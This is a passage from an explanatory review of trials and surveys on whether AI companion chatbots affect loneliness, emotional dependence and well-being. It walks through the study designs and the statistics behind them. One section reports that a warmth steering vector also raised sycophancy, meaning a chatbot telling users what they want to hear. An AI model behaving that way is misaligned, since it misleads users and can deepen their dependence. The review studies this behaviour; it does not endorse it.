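Loneliness fell slightly overall, which doesn't fit well with the idea that ChatGPT generally makes people lonely. But every group had the chatbot, so the fall doesn't show that ChatGPT helped either.

Ophir and colleagues nevertheless think the main takeaway should be the fall in loneliness, especially the larger fall with the engaging voice. They are much more critical of the evidence of harm. They doubt that about five minutes of use a day could make people lonely, but by the same reasoning it would be surprising if that little use did much to relieve loneliness. The advantage of the engaging voice also no longer holds in the revision.

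They also argue that a waiting-list group, which gets nothing until the study ends, would not be enough because it can't separate the effect of personal conversation from that of using a chatbot at all. They would prefer to compare against the non-personal groups. That comparison can test whether personal conversation matters, but testing whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier than not using it requires some participants to go without it. A later trial at the University of British Columbia included people without a chatbot, and UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that a supportive chatbot was no more effective than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

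### The people who left

Fang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people, and 61% of them did not finish. The bigger concern is people who left after the researchers assigned them a condition, because their reasons for leaving may have depended on which chatbot they got. Earlier departures could not unbalance the groups, though they may have made the remaining participants less typical.

If 280 people start in a personal-topic group and the conversations make 28 of them lonelier, the true rate of harm is 10%. If 21 of the 28 quit and 109 people finish, only 7 of the finishers will have been harmed, or about 6%, and the trial would understate the harm. The trial could also overstate the harm, because people who find ChatGPT dull have little reason to keep talking to it every day, and if they quit, those most likely to become attached would remain. Comparing the drop-out rates of the nine groups,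 and the starting scores of people who left with those of people who stayed, could suggest which bias is more likely. It could not rule out either, since people may leave because of something that happens after the first questionnaire.

### Dependence after the first week

The researchers first measured emotional dependence at the end of week one. Waiting was sensible because people can't say whether they need a chatbot they haven't used. But they used the week-one score as the baseline, so it already includes any effect of the first week.

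Suppose the engaging voice raised dependence from 1.2 to 1.6 within a week and kept it there, while people who typed stayed at 1.2. An analysis that adjusts for week-one scores could attribute the whole difference at week four to those scores and report no effect of voice. The finding that conditions had no significant effect on dependence is therefore mainly about the last three weeks. If attachment to a chatbot forms quickly, the analysis may have missed an earlier effect.

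The same delay affects the link between dependence and time spent with ChatGPT. People who took to ChatGPT in the first few days may already have been spending more time with it and scoring higher on dependence when the researchers took their first measurement. Adjusting for that score removes some of the early effect of use, if there was one. The adjustment also doesn't rule out that early dependence led to heavier use in the following weeks.

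A simple partial remedy would be to compare dependence across the assigned groups at week one, treating the score as a result instead of a baseline, and again at week four without adjusting for the week-one score. Random assignment makes both comparisons fair, apart from the effects of drop-out, though they would be less precise.

### Using time as a warning sign, and testing it as a cause

OpenAI could treat unusually long use as a reason to check how someone is doing, even if long use doesn't cause problems such as loneliness. But a weak correlation is a poor guide to which individuals are struggling. If the correlation between time spent using ChatGPT and loneliness were 0.1, for example, about 53 of every 100 heavier-than-average users would be lonelier than average, compared with 47 of every 100 lighter users.

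Testing whether time itself does harm requires researchers to assign it, as Ophir and colleagues recommend. They could ask half the participants to talk for at least 5 minutes a day and the other half for at least 30. Some people would ignore the request, so the fair comparison is between everyone asked for 5 minutes and everyone asked for 30, however long they actually talked. If the two groups averaged 6 and 24 minutes, and finished with loneliness scores of 2.20 and 2.29, the estimated effect of each extra daily minute would be

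(2.29 − 2.20) / (24 − 6) = 0.005 points.

This assumes that asking people to have longer conversations affects their loneliness only by making them talk for longer, and not in other ways, such as making them resent the task or cancel plans to finish it. A third group with no chatbot would show whether even six minutes of use a day made a difference.

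## Trials that vary the chatbot's warmth or compare it with other activities

The four-week ChatGPT trial gave all participants the same underlying model and had no group without a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute varied how strongly the chatbot's behavior invited friendship. Other researchers have compared a chatbot with word games, a diary or another person.

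### Adjusting warmth in small steps

Researchers can make a chatbot warmer by giving it written instructions, but users can undo these by asking it to act more like a tool. When Kirk and colleagues simulated such requests, models instructed to be warm dropped by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, which would erase the difference between the groups in a trial.

They used a *steering vector* instead. Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, which the model's layers update one after another before it produces the next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length. The researchers multiply it by a number of their choice and add it at one layer:

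new list = original list + multiplier × vector.

If the original list begins 0.4, −1.2 and the vector begins 0.2, 0.6, a multiplier of 0.5 gives 0.5, −0.9. A negative multiplier pushes the numbers the other way and makes the replies colder and more formal. A multiplier of zero leaves the model unchanged.

To find a vector that worked, the team assembled about 16,000 training examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same prompt. Training adjusted the vector to raise a score that is roughly

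log(P′(warm) / P(warm)) − log(P′(cool) / P(cool)),

where P is the model's probability of giving a reply without the vector and P′ is its probability with the vector. If adding the vector doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cool one, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. The same vector also had to make the cool reply more likely when the researchers subtracted it.

The trial used five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, with relationship-seeking multipliers of −1 (coldest), −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 (warmest). If a user said he was dreading his custody hearing, the warmest version might say that it knew how waiting feels and had been thinking about him, while the coldest might list the documents to take to court. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that relationship-seeking rose steadily with the multiplier and that the replies stayed coherent.

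The vector also changed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of multipliers than the trial used. Some of the effects that the trial attributes to warmth may therefore come from the chatbot agreeing with users.

### Twenty conversations or one

In the main trial, 2,028 participants, chosen to match the UK adult population, talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy debates, with a chatbot that either could or could not draw on their earlier conversations. In a second study, 1,506 other people had one conversation and returned a month later to answer the final questions.

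Nearly nine in ten people finished each study, a far higher share than in the ChatGPT trial. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-session study, so comparisons between the five versions are more reliable than comparisons between one conversation and twenty.

### Falling appeal and rising sadness

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. The warm versions' ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or only about three points over the month. The cool versions' ratings rose by 0.19 points per session, which accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing. People found the warm and cool versions equally helpful throughout.

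*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that found a similar loss of interest. In it, 118 people had seven short conversations with Mitsuku, an older social chatbot. They found it less socially attractive as the weeks passed and did not come to see it as a friend.

Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress with one weekly item, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Ratings averaged six points higher for the warm versions than the cool ones. They also rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, somewhat faster for the warmer ones.

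Most of that rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. A group that scored 40 for three weeks and 46.4 in the fourth would also show the trial's average rise of 1.92 points a week, even though its score didn't change until the last week. People may also have been sad partly about losing a paid daily task. These explanations apply to people with cool chatbots too, so they don't account for the six-point gap. Because people were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to conclude that the steering caused the gap, though six points out of 100 is modest.

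People felt less understood by the chatbot each week, and the decline was faster with the warmer versions. Over the whole month, the warm versions still scored about ten points higher than the cool ones on feeling understood.

Emotional topics had a larger effect on reliance than warmth did. Reliance in this study means wishing to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and using what it said. People assigned to emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those assigned to politics, and the gap grew over the month. Part of this difference is to be expected, because a conversation about a difficult brother gives people more to act on than a debate about NHS reform.

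Giving the chatbot a memory had little effect on most outcomes, although participants noticed the memory. They also thought warm versions remembered more than cool ones, even when neither had a memory of earlier conversations.

### Moderate warmth had the strongest effects

Liking, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a multiplier of about 0.5 and were lower with the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people are put off when a chatbot shows too much emotion or claims experiences it can't have had, much as they may find an almost human robot unsettling. Their preliminary study makes it unlikely that incoherent replies caused the drop.

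The effect was strongest at moderate warmth, which suggests that people have some resistance to an overly warm chatbot. A developer therefore can't assume a product is harmless because it is less effusive than a companion app. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.3, closer to the setting with the strongest effect than to the warmest one.

### The choice to say goodbye

People may report sadness on a questionnaire without feeling much, so the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time but did not change participants' pay.

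After a month, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye, compared with 28% in the single-session study. The odds doubled, but the share rose by only a little over half. The paper describes the first group as twice as likely to say goodbye, which is true only of the odds. The 28% is a useful baseline for how many people say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity, since many people say "please" to machines and few form a deep bond in one conversation.

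Those who said goodbye reported much more separation distress than those who left (66 against 36 out of 100), which is good evidence that the questionnaire item measures something real. The goodbye choice is less convincing as a test of warmth. Moderately warm versions had the highest goodbye rate, but the coldest version's was also high, and overall the warm and cool versions did not differ significantly. Kirk and colleagues think people were curious how such a businesslike chatbot would respond. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the other versions.

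Warm versions also increased people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship by about six points compared with cool ones, and emotional topics raised it by about seven. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. These increases suggest a cycle in which using a companionable chatbot makes people want another, but stated intentions are weaker evidence of this than downloads would be.

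### Health after a month

Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Warmth had no detectable effect on either score. The estimated effects were −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13). These intervals make a large average benefit or harm from warmth unlikely within a month.

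People assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.09 standard deviations. The politics group had better emotional health than people in the single-session study, while the emotional group had about the same. The researchers therefore describe emotional conversations as a missed opportunity, not a direct harm.

That interpretation depends on the two studies having similar participants. If people in the month-long study would have improved anyway, emotional conversations could have held them back. If they would have stayed the same, a month of arguing about policy with a chatbot improved their emotional health. That would be surprising and worth repeating in a randomized comparison.

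Lonelier participants did not find the chatbots more engaging, but they were more interested in AI companionship afterwards. The researchers also tested whether lonely people, heavy AI users or other groups reacted differently to a warm chatbot combined with emotional topics. None of the 104 tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This doesn't rule out a particularly sensitive minority, since detecting differences between groups takes far more participants than detecting an average effect.

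### One extra person in 23

Average trends can hide people who move in opposite directions, so Kirk and colleagues fitted two straight lines for each person, one to the daily ratings of liking and one to the four weekly ratings of separation distress. They then sorted people by whether each line rose or fell. For about 23% of people, liking fell while distress rose, a pattern the researchers call "decoupled dependency".

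The pattern was more common with warm versions than with cool ones, with an *odds ratio* of 1.28. Odds compare the people who show a pattern with those who don't. If 20% of people with a cool chatbot fit the profile, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.28 gives 0.32 for people with a warm chatbot, and converting back to a share gives

0.32 / (1 + 0.32) = 24.2%.

The difference in this example is 4.2 percentage points. Dividing 1 by 0.042 gives a *number needed to harm* of about 24, which means that one more person is affected for about every 24 exposed to the risk. The researchers' own figure is 23, which fits rates of about 21% with cool versions and 25% with warm ones.

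The number needed to harm is quite uncertain. If about 800 people used the two warm versions and 800 used the two cool ones, the 95% interval for a difference of 4.3 percentage points would run from about 0.2 to 8.5, and the number needed to harm could be anywhere from 12 to more than 400. In an earlier version of the paper, it was 20 overall and 12 when people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional topics were compared with people who had neither.

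The number also depends on how common the profile is. If only 2% of people with cool chatbots met a stricter definition of dependence, the same odds ratio would imply about 2.5% of people with warm chatbots, or one more person in roughly 180.

"Harm" is also a strong word for this outcome. Nadia would fit the profile if her chatbot became slightly less engaging after the first week and she was slightly sadder when the study ended, even if she had no trouble coping without it. The trial's health questionnaires could detect actual harm, and they showed no average difference between warm and cool versions.

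### How many would fit the profile by chance

The classification puts everyone in one of four groups, however small their changes. If nobody's feelings truly changed and each line rose or fell at random, about 25% of people would have falling liking and rising distress, which is slightly more than the trial found.

A better estimate allows for the general rise in distress. In the earlier version of the paper, distress rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 42.5%. If the two trends were unrelated, the share with both would be 0.682 × 0.425, or 29%.

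| Liking | Separation distress | Observed share | Share expected if the trends were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| Falling | Falling | 19.1% | 13.5% |
| Rising | Falling | 12.7% | 18.3% |
| Falling | Rising | 23.4% | 29.0% |

The worrying combination was therefore less common than it would have been if trends in liking and wanting were unrelated. The two tended to move together. The revised paper's figures differ slightly but lead to the same conclusion.

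How the researchers drew the lines could also have put people in this group. Their statistical model pulls each person's line towards the average, more strongly when their answers are erratic or few. Distress rose on average, so someone with four erratic answers would tend to get a rising line too. The sadness in the final week would then count as growing attachment for many people who had felt much the same until then.

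The paper's main text does not give the rate expected by chance. A second analysis comes closest to addressing this by using the size of each trend as well as its direction. Kirk and colleagues subtracted each person's trend in liking from their trend in distress. The difference was 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations larger for people with warm chatbots, emotional topics or both. This supports the claim that these conditions make liking and wanting diverge on average, but it doesn't show how many of the 23% had really changed.

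This criticism weakens the comparison between warm and cool versions less than it weakens the 23% figure. Random variation should affect both groups alike, so it can't easily explain why one has more people with the profile. It may even hide part of the difference, because people who fit the profile by chance are mixed in with those who belong there. The researchers could estimate how often people fit the profile by chance from their existing data, by shuffling the order of each person's ratings many times and sorting people again each time.

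### Replika or word games

Kirk and colleagues can show how a warm chatbot's effects differ from a cool one's, but not how either compares with spending the time on something else. Guingrich and Graziano, psychologists at Princeton University, randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play the *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent screenshots as proof and took part 6.6 days a week on average. Of the 155 who finished, 78 used Replika and 77 played the games.

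The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, satisfaction with their social lives or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. But with about 77 people per group, a simple comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. A large effect of Replika is therefore unlikely, but a moderate effect in either direction is still quite possible.

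The groups differed only in how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment. After one and two weeks, Replika users averaged about 1.9 on a five-point scale and puzzle players about 1.5. By the third week the difference was no longer significant. Chatting may have reminded people of what they were missing, or the puzzles may have taken their minds off it. The difference could also be due to chance, since the study measured so many outcomes several times.

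Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to think it had helped their relationships, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day. Yet they did not score differently on the separate questionnaire about social health. People can believe a chatbot is good for their friendships when a broader measure shows no change, which is a reason to be cautious about testimonials. Some people who played the word games also attributed a mind to them, so people seem to do this to some degree with almost anything they use daily.

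Guingrich and Graziano also tested whether Replika was habit-forming. Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Fourteen of the Replika users (22%) had kept chatting after the trial ended, compared with 40 of the game players (62%). At the time of the survey, six people were still using Replika and 26 were still playing.

This is evidence that a few weeks with a companion app are not enough to make most people keep using it. It is weaker evidence about dependence, since any of the six remaining Replika users might have been miserable without it. The trial also assigned Replika to people who had not sought a companion. An earlier five-week trial that the paper describes measured dependence more directly. People who talked to a chatbot every day about social and emotional matters became more attached to it but not more dependent.

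### A chatbot or another student

The University of British Columbia trial enrolled 296 students in their first term at university, when many have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. For two weeks, they either texted a chatbot called Sam, texted another new student or wrote a one-sentence diary entry each day. The researchers had designed Sam to act like an ideal friend who listened, checked in and never judged.

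Only the students who texted each other became less lonely. Sam was no better than the diary at reducing loneliness, though students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the diary. UBC reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathetic messages does not explain why Sam did less for loneliness than they did.

The students expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks people may need to give support as well as receive it. That is plausible, but the trial did not vary whether students could give support, and a human partner offers other things too. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out that a fellow student can invite someone to a study group or a campus event. A third of the students in the human pairs exchanged contact details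 at the end.

If Li is right, a developer could try to make a chatbot less isolating by giving it troubles of its own for users to help with. But if De Freitas is right that people find it harder to leave a companion that seems to need them, the same feature could make users more dependent.

The comparison may have favored the human partners because they met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. De Freitas also notes that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, students would have had to explain themselves again each day, although memory made little difference in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

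Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, so a chatbot had little loneliness to relieve. Human partners still helped, even though the same was true for them. But students with many potential friends nearby have better alternatives to a chatbot than a housebound widower does. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC that a chatbot might be more valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

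After the trial, students were more likely to keep talking to Sam than to keep up the diary, and most likely to keep texting each other. Replika scored lower than word games on a similar measure, so whether a chatbot looks habit-forming depends a good deal on the activity it is compared with.

At least one longer trial had more favourable results. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than students without it and felt more connected to their university. People who know they have been given a wellness app may expect to feel better, and a comparison group that gets nothing doesn't control for that. But a chatbot designed to support well-being may do more good than one designed only to be a friend.

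### Relief that lasts an evening

The most favourable evidence for companions comes from studies that measure loneliness immediately after use. In experiments by De Freitas and three colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a task-based assistant. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard.

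Two differences may explain why this appears to contradict the student trial, in which a human partner was clearly better. Students in that trial texted their partner every day for two weeks and might meet them again, while participants in these experiments talked to a stranger. The experiments also measured loneliness around the time of a session, while the student trial used a standard loneliness scale before the two weeks and the day after. According to 404 Media, Li agrees that people feel better right after a chat.

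Suppose Colin's loneliness is 50 out of 100 each evening before he opens ChatGPT, falls to 44 by the time he closes it, and is back to 50 by the next evening. A researcher who asks him immediately before and after each session will correctly record a six-point fall on both the first day and the twenty-eighth. Another researcher who asks him before the first session and again a day after the last will also be correct in finding no change.

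Whether relief adds up depends on how much of it survives until the next session. If each session lowers loneliness by *d* points, and a share *k* of the total relief remains when the next one starts, the level before each session eventually settles at

*kd* / (1 − *k*)

points below where it began. With *d* at 6 and only a tenth of the relief surviving, Colin ends up about 0.7 points less lonely, which few trials could detect. If half survived, he would end up six points less lonely. De Freitas reports that the benefit of an AI companion recurred over a week of daily use without building up, which suggests that little of it lasted until the next day.

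A trial's results also depend on the questions used to measure loneliness. Loneliness scales include statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone", which describe the state of a person's relationships. A kind chatbot can improve a student's mood for an hour without changing whether that statement is true, whereas becoming friends with a fellow student does change it.

In a single trial, Kirk and colleagues also found that warm versions of the chatbot left people in a better mood than cool ones, by about three points out of 100 after each conversation, but the advantage shrank over the month and emotional health did not improve.

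Short-lived relief can still help on a bad night. It could also encourage dependence, since a person whose loneliness returns every evening has a reason to open the app every evening. That doesn't seem to be the usual pattern, because few participants continued after the researchers stopped paying them. Fewer than one in ten of the Replika users who answered the follow-up were still chatting four weeks later, and very few of the students kept chatting with Sam.

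## Surveys that follow users over months

Unlike most participants in the trials, people who become dependent on a chatbot presumably keep using it without being paid. Researchers can study them by surveying the same people repeatedly as they go about their ordinary lives. They can also use a single survey to estimate how many people use chatbots for comfort or company.

### How many people use chatbots for comfort or company

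Kirk and colleagues found that a third of the British adults they surveyed had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The odds of having done so in the past year fell by about 2% with each extra year of age, so the odds for a 55-year-old were a little over half those for a 25-year-old. The sample matched the UK census, but everyone in it had agreed to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month, so it probably included few people who dislike AI.

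*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a poll by Elon University that *Washington Post* staff helped to design. (Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI users has the same title.) YouGov interviewed 4,268 US adult internet users between 18 and 22 May 2026. The researchers classed people as "AI companion users" if they had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes: entertainment, sharing thoughts and experiences, advice on personal matters, companionship when lonely, discussing feelings, role-play, or romantic chat. This definition covered 27% of online adults.

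Entertainment was the most common of the seven, at 66% of the group, and someone who used AI only for entertainment would qualify. Narrower definitions give much lower figures. About 32% of the group had discussed their feelings with AI, which is roughly 9% of online adults (0.32 × 27%). The equivalent figures are about 5% for companionship when lonely and about 2% for romantic chat.

Wording changed the answers even among the same 1,000 people. When they picked purposes from a list, 20% chose loneliness, but 38% agreed that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone". When asked whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes, but 17% called it "somewhat like a friend or confidante" when the other options were that it was just a tool, or mostly a tool with some friendly conversation.

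Rainie and Husser came closest to measuring dependence when they asked people how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. Of those asked, 24% said they would miss it a lot, equivalent to 6–7% of online adults, while 36% said they would not miss it at all. People can miss something a lot without needing it, so the share of online adults who are emotionally dependent is probably lower than 6–7%.

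Young people's answers also vary with the question. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey, published that November, of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. ConnectSafely's *1 in 3 Teens Are Using AI Companions for Social Interaction* reports that 52% of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month, but only 33% use them for social purposes such as emotional support, friendship or role-play.

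| Survey | People surveyed | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support, past year | 33% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | The same, daily | 4% |
| Rainie and Husser | US adults online | Any of seven purposes, including entertainment, past six months | 27% |
| Rainie and Husser | US adults online | Companionship when lonely, past six months | About 5% |
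| Gallup, reported by Gault | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Gallup, reported by Gault | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | Asked AI for advice | 68% |
| ConnectSafely | US teenagers, 13–17 | Used AI companions for social interaction | 33% |

The 33% figure appears three times, but the respondents differed in age and country and answered different questions, so the agreement is probably a coincidence.

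Young people who used AI as a companion were lonelier, though Gallup cautioned that its survey can't show why.

### The cross-lagged design

Researchers can get further by asking the same people about both loneliness and chatbot use at least twice. They then test whether each one predicts later change in the other. This is a *cross-lagged* design, and its simplest version fits two equations:

later loneliness = *a* + *b* × earlier loneliness + *c* × earlier use

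later use = *d* + *e* × earlier use + *f* × earlier loneliness

The numbers of interest are *c* and *f*, which can both be positive at once. If *c* is positive, people who used chatbots more ended up lonelier than others who had started out equally lonely. If *f* is positive, lonelier people went on to use chatbots more than others who had started with the same amount of use.

In this made-up example, 200 people have the same average loneliness in January, on a scale from 0 to 100.

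| | Loneliness in January | Loneliness in May |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people who used a chatbot for company in January | 50 | 53 |
| 100 people who did not | 50 | 50 |

Here *c* is 3 points. To find *f*, the researcher might compare people who all used a chatbot twice a week in January. If by May those who scored 60 for loneliness were using it three times a week and those who scored 40 were still using it twice, *f* is 1/20, or one extra session a week for every 20 points of loneliness.

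The order of events looks like good evidence that the chatbot made people lonelier, but a life event could produce the same table. Perhaps ten of the January users had partners who had just moved out. They began talking to a chatbot straight away, but their friends were rallying round, so they still scored 50. By May the friends had stopped calling and the ten scored 80, while the other 90 users had not changed. The average for all 100 is then

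(10 × 80 + 90 × 50) / 100 = 53.

The chatbot had no effect on anyone. A researcher could adjust for a separation or another event only if the survey covered it.

Lasting differences between people also make these surveys hard to interpret. Some people are lonelier than average for decades and also spend more time online, and a simple cross-lagged model can make it look as if one leads to the other. If researchers survey the same people enough times, they can check whether someone who uses a chatbot more than their own average later becomes lonelier than their own average.

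In *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026), researchers surveyed 753 Finnish adults six times and accounted for stable differences between them. When people's internet use was more problematic than usual, they were also lonelier than usual, but neither predicted the other six or twelve months later. Either the two affect each other within days or weeks, too quickly for surveys so far apart to detect, or other events raise both together.

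### Four surveys in a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, at four-month intervals. Each time, participants reported how often they had used chatbots in the past four months for social purposes, including regular conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions. PsyPost reports that 26–30% had done so in each survey, and that the average frequency did not change significantly over the year.

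Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. Using a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt, they found that isolation predicted more social chatbot use four months later, and more use predicted more isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

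The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier. The single question about isolation may have detected a real effect that the broader measure of connection missed. This could happen if feelings of isolation respond quickly to how people spend their time, while their sense of connection changes too slowly to shift much in four months.

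Another explanation is that a single question measures loneliness less reliably than the broader measure. As in the four-week ChatGPT trial, adjusting for an imperfect measure of loneliness can create a false link with chatbot use. If use and measured loneliness have a correlation of 0.2, and answers to the single question have a correlation of only 0.6 between surveys purely because they are noisy, the formula used for that trial gives a false link of about 0.08 standard deviations. With a steadier measure that has a correlation of 0.9 between surveys, the false link is only about 0.02. Chatbot use could therefore seem to predict loneliness on the single question but not on the broader measure, even if it had no effect. Comparing each person with their own average would largely avoid this error.

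The researchers also asked about major life events, including moving, break-ups, new relationships and becoming a parent. PsyPost reports that these events did not predict a rise in chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the results, unlike the separations in the example above. The list could miss other events, such as Colin's custody dispute.

Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey, 979 (46%) completed all four and 466 completed three. The other third completed one or two, and those who completed only one provide no information about change. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions. That seems right, because the more worrying result depends on one question.

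### A year on Character.AI

Most of Folk and Dunn's participants were not using chatbots socially at any given survey. *Living with AI Companions*, from September 2026, followed people who already used a companion app. The researchers surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. They used the same recruitment rules as Zhang and colleagues' earlier study of the app, and the two studies share several researchers. The samples may well overlap, so it would be unwise to count the studies as independent evidence.

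The study lost 63% of its participants, mostly because about 704 people had stopped using Prolific, the recruitment website, and the researchers could not invite them back. Of the remaining 478 or so, 92% returned. Those who returned had used Character.AI less intensively at the start and had lower well-being than those who did not. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can show how the missing heavy users were doing.

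A quarter of those who returned (108 people) had stopped using chatbots. Among everyone who returned, people who had used Character.AI one standard deviation more intensively at the first survey used it 0.43 standard deviations more intensively a year later. They also used it more for companionship (0.32) and disclosed more to it (0.28), after adjustment for how much they had done so at the start. This fits the idea that heavy users gradually come to use chatbots for companionship. But the intensity scale includes emotional connection, so some heavy users may already have been attached to their chatbots at the first survey.

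The results for well-being are weaker than the paper's subtitle, *Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction*, suggests. Early use had no significant direct link with later well-being, only an indirect one. People who used Character.AI intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and those who did had lower well-being at that time. For intensity of use, this indirect association was −0.03 standard deviations. Adding the direct estimate, also −0.03, gives a total of about −0.06.

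The second half of that indirect link comes from answers people gave in a single survey. Someone who lost their job eight months into the study, became unhappy and then started talking to a chatbot every night would add to the association, even though the unhappiness came first. The researchers' equations predicting later use also leave out earlier well-being, so they do not test whether unhappy people went on to use the app more. Folk and Dunn found that pattern on both of their measures.

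The claim about human contact has the same weakness, because the researchers asked about time spent with people in person only at the second survey. People who used Character.AI more intensively reported less of it (−0.17), and people with less of it had lower well-being (about 0.145 for each standard deviation). Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through human contact:

−0.17 × 0.145 = −0.025.

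Lower in-person contact accounts for only about 30% of the association between intensity of chatbot use and well-being, although the abstract presents it as the main explanation. The remaining association was −0.06, more than twice the part that in-person contact accounts for. The proportions are similar for companionship use and self-disclosure. The researchers emphasise that the remaining association was not statistically significant, but this does not show that it was zero.

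Displacement is still plausible, since an evening spent with a chatbot can't be spent at a friend's house. To test it, the researchers would need to measure in-person contact in three or more surveys and check whether it falls after chatbot use rises and before well-being drops.

### Motives as an early warning

People's motives for using AI, like their loneliness, might predict later problems. To study these motives, Suh, Hadley and Saha (*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, November 2026) followed up a five-week experiment from 2024 in which some participants had talked to a chatbot every day about social and emotional matters. At the end of that experiment, 149 people had rated four motives for using AI: escape from stress or responsibility, social contact, entertainment, and getting information or improving their abilities. A year later, 114 of them (77%) answered a version of the Problematic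 ChatGPT Use Scale.

All four motives predicted higher scores for problematic use. On a scale from 1 to 5, scores were 0.33 points higher for each additional standard deviation of social motivation, 0.31 for escape, 0.29 for entertainment and 0.20 for practical motives. Suh and colleagues warn against ranking the motives, because many people gave the lowest possible answers on escape and social contact, and many gave the highest on practical use.

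Loneliness in 2024 had almost no correlation with problematic use in 2025 (0.03), but loneliness in 2025 did correlate with problematic use that same year (0.29). This resembles the Finnish finding that the two rise together but neither predicts the other over time. However, the study had only 114 people, so it could easily have missed a weak link over time.

The researchers also asked what people used AI for. Using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motivation and problematic use, while how often people used it accounted for 22%. This supports the view that hours are a poor measure of dependence. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because the scale for problematic use includes turning to a chatbot when helpless or anxious, so it partly measures emotional use. Participants also answered both sets of questions in the same survey.

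The researchers also measured problematic use only once, so someone with a strong social motive in August 2024 may already have been losing sleep over a chatbot then. Motives changed little over the year (a correlation of 0.75), so asking about them early may mostly identify people who have the same habits throughout. To show that motives give advance warning, a study would have to start with people who have no problem and find out who develops one.

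Social motives would not yet make a good screening test. The average score for problematic use was 1.62, and only seven people scored above the midpoint of 3. About 63 people had at least some social motivation. Even if all seven high scorers were among them, a test that flagged everyone with a social motive would be wrong about roughly eight of every nine people it flagged.

The version of the scale the researchers used gives little information about emotional dependence. They left out the item about anxiety and irritability when the chatbot is unavailable, because another questionnaire in the survey covered it. The 35 people who did not return were also younger and more impulsive than those who did, and 74% of them had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned. The study may therefore have lost some of the people most likely to develop a problem.

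### How the surveys compare with the trials

The trials, including those by Fang and colleagues and Guingrich and Graziano, found little effect on loneliness or health either way. The surveys suggest some harm, but the estimates from Character.AI are so small that they hardly contradict the trials. The total association of −0.06 standard deviations falls within the range that Kirk and colleagues could not rule out for the effect of a warm chatbot on emotional health (−0.10 to 0.06). However, the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first comes from comparing people who chose how much to use a chatbot and the second from comparing people whom researchers assigned to different chatbots.

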